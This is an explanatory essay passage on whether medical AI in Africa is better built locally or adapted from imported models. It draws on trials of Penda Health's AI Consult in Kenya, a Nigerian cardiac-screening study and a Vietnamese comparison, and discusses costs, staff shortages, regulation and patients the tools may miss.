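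Penda's first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, ran only when clinicians clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. The next version checked notes automatically. Penda's staff wrote Kenyan guidelines, common local diseases and clinic procedures into its instructions, and stopped it from asking for tests that the clinics could not do. They also found that warnings arrived too slowly when many clinicians used the system at once, and had the software redesigned.

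Clinicians ignored many of the AI tool's warnings. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning. For clinicians without the tool, it counts the warnings they would have received. The share was 35% to 40% in both groups at first. After Penda introduced coaching and personal feedback, it fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others.

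The later trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may help explain its weaker results. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial and judged 918 to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases.

Local staff also have to catch errors that a foreign developer might not recognise. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 consultations that used the system's first version. The advice fitted local guidelines in 99% of cases, but in 115 cases (7.8%) it included a potentially harmful recommendation, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes.

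In one case, the model flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although lower readings are normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. In another, it misread "FGC" (fair general condition) as female genital circumcision. Developers could probably prevent both mistakes by adding a sentence or two to the model's instructions, without collecting any patient data.

### What building locally could add

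The Nigerian and Kenyan studies show that a foreign model can be useful without being rebuilt locally, which is evidence against the claim that medical AI for Africa always has to be built there from the ground up. But AI Consult was partly a local product. Penda designed it with its record software supplier, and only the underlying model came from OpenAI. Penda could also switch to another company's model.

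Neither study tested Moorosi's point about language. The notes OpenAI published from AI Consult are in English, and patients never see the tool. The Nigerian algorithms analysed heart signals, not words. A chatbot that advised patients in Luo or Hausa might have the weaknesses Moorosi describes, and a locally built model could then have an advantage.

Building locally could also protect hospitals from decisions made abroad. The stethoscopes in the Nigerian trial would have been nearly useless without their apps, and the companies decided where to offer them. A hospital with its own model would be less exposed to such decisions or to a sudden price increase, which is one reason supporters of data sovereignty want AI built locally. But a local developer can also raise prices or go out of business.

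The fairest test would compare a locally built model with an imported one that local staff had adapted with equal care. The Vietnamese study comes closest. The adapted model performed better than the locally built one in one hospital and equally well in the other. On that evidence, a hospital with limited money should usually try adapting a good existing model first.

The case for choosing problems locally doesn't depend on who builds the model. The ECG algorithm came from a dataset of mostly older Americans. It became a possible screening test for Nigerian mothers because a team from the Mayo Clinic and Nigerian hospitals chose to work on a disease that is unusually common in Nigeria. A company selling to American hospitals would have had little commercial reason to start with Nigerian mothers.

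That example shows the value of choosing the right problem, but Nigerian researchers did not make the choice alone. Comparing the health benefits of locally chosen projects with those of projects chosen elsewhere would provide stronger evidence, but none of these studies did so.

### Shortages of staff, computing and money

Running a model can be very cheap. In the Kenyan trial, GPT-4o cost about $0.04 per patient. Penda receives nearly half a million visits a year, so using the model for all of them would cost about $20,000 a year. Agweyu and colleagues found that spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient with the tool. But the $0.04 excludes the cost of the record system, engineers and coaching. A hospital with paper records would have to pay for most of that before it could use the model.

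Staff are harder to find. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. *Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa* (Segun-Omosehin, Omiye and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nigeria has one cardiologist for about every 475,000 people, and that up to 18% of countries in the region had no registered cardiologists in 2020. The six teaching hospitals in the Nigerian trial had 27 cardiologists between them, and many highly qualified trainees leave the country.

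The same clinicians would have to label local data, confirm an algorithm's results and treat the patients it identifies. If screening flags one woman in five and the hospital's only cardiologist does the ultrasound scans, the cardiologist will have less time for patients who are already ill. Yang and colleagues also warn that spending on AI could take money from more urgent needs, such as reliable electricity.

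Africa's small share of the world's data centres matters most for training large models. United Nations University's *Africa's Artificial Intelligence Future Needs Local Roots* argues for building more data centres in Africa, including for hospitals. Penda ran AI Consult without its own data centre by using OpenAI's online service, which returned answers in under three seconds on average. But this approach requires a good internet connection, and the Nigerian researchers had to buy portable Wi-Fi devices to keep their study software running. A small model that runs on a hospital's own computer would be more practical where connections are poor.

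Testing can cost much more than running a model. After the Kenyan trial, simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The researchers decided against extending the trial because of the cost and logistics. A single clinic could not run a study that size, but it can check a threshold or review a few hundred pieces of advice from a model.

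Much of the money comes from outside donors and companies. OpenAI paid for the first large Penda study, and two of the Nigerian hospitals got their advanced ultrasound machines through donations or research grants. The University of Cape Town's *AI in Africa* (2025) reports that the Lacuna Fund has helped African researchers build more than 75 open datasets in fields including health, farming and languages. The report also calls for regional collections of data under common rules. Countries could share the cost, but they would still have to choose thresholds locally.

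Regulators also need the capacity to check medical AI. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. Ethics committees and other government bodies approved the research, but approving a study is not the same as checking a product before clinics use it. If no regulator checks a tool, each clinic has to judge for itself whether it is safe.

### Patients whom local developers can miss

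Local developers, like foreign ones, can neglect poor, rural or minority patients because they need customers and find it easiest to collect data in cities. Most Nigerian AI start-ups work on finance, farming, digital identity or chatbots, and fewer work on health. Segun-Omosehin and colleagues listed several health platforms in Kenya that use AI, but found little or no evidence that the platforms work and no published validation studies from Kenya or elsewhere in Africa.

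Even careful local projects can leave people out. Most of Penda's clinics serve low- and middle-income neighbourhoods, but the clinics are private and urban, so their results may not apply to a rural public clinic. The Nigerian trial took place in teaching hospitals, and some patients struggled to attend all their appointments because they had to travel so far. In 2023 only about 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa used the internet, so an app built in Lagos or Nairobi could miss most of the region's population as easily as one built in California.

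Language can also divide people within a country. A health chatbot based on MzansiLM might serve speakers of South Africa's 11 official written languages much better than an American one would, but it could still fail a migrant from Mozambique or someone who speaks a smaller local language.

Local developers may be more likely to notice such gaps, as when the Nigerian team hired women to do heart tests. But Yang and colleagues could not check for gaps between demographic groups in Vietnam because their data lacked some of the necessary details. Even the models built there might have worked worse for some patients without anyone knowing.
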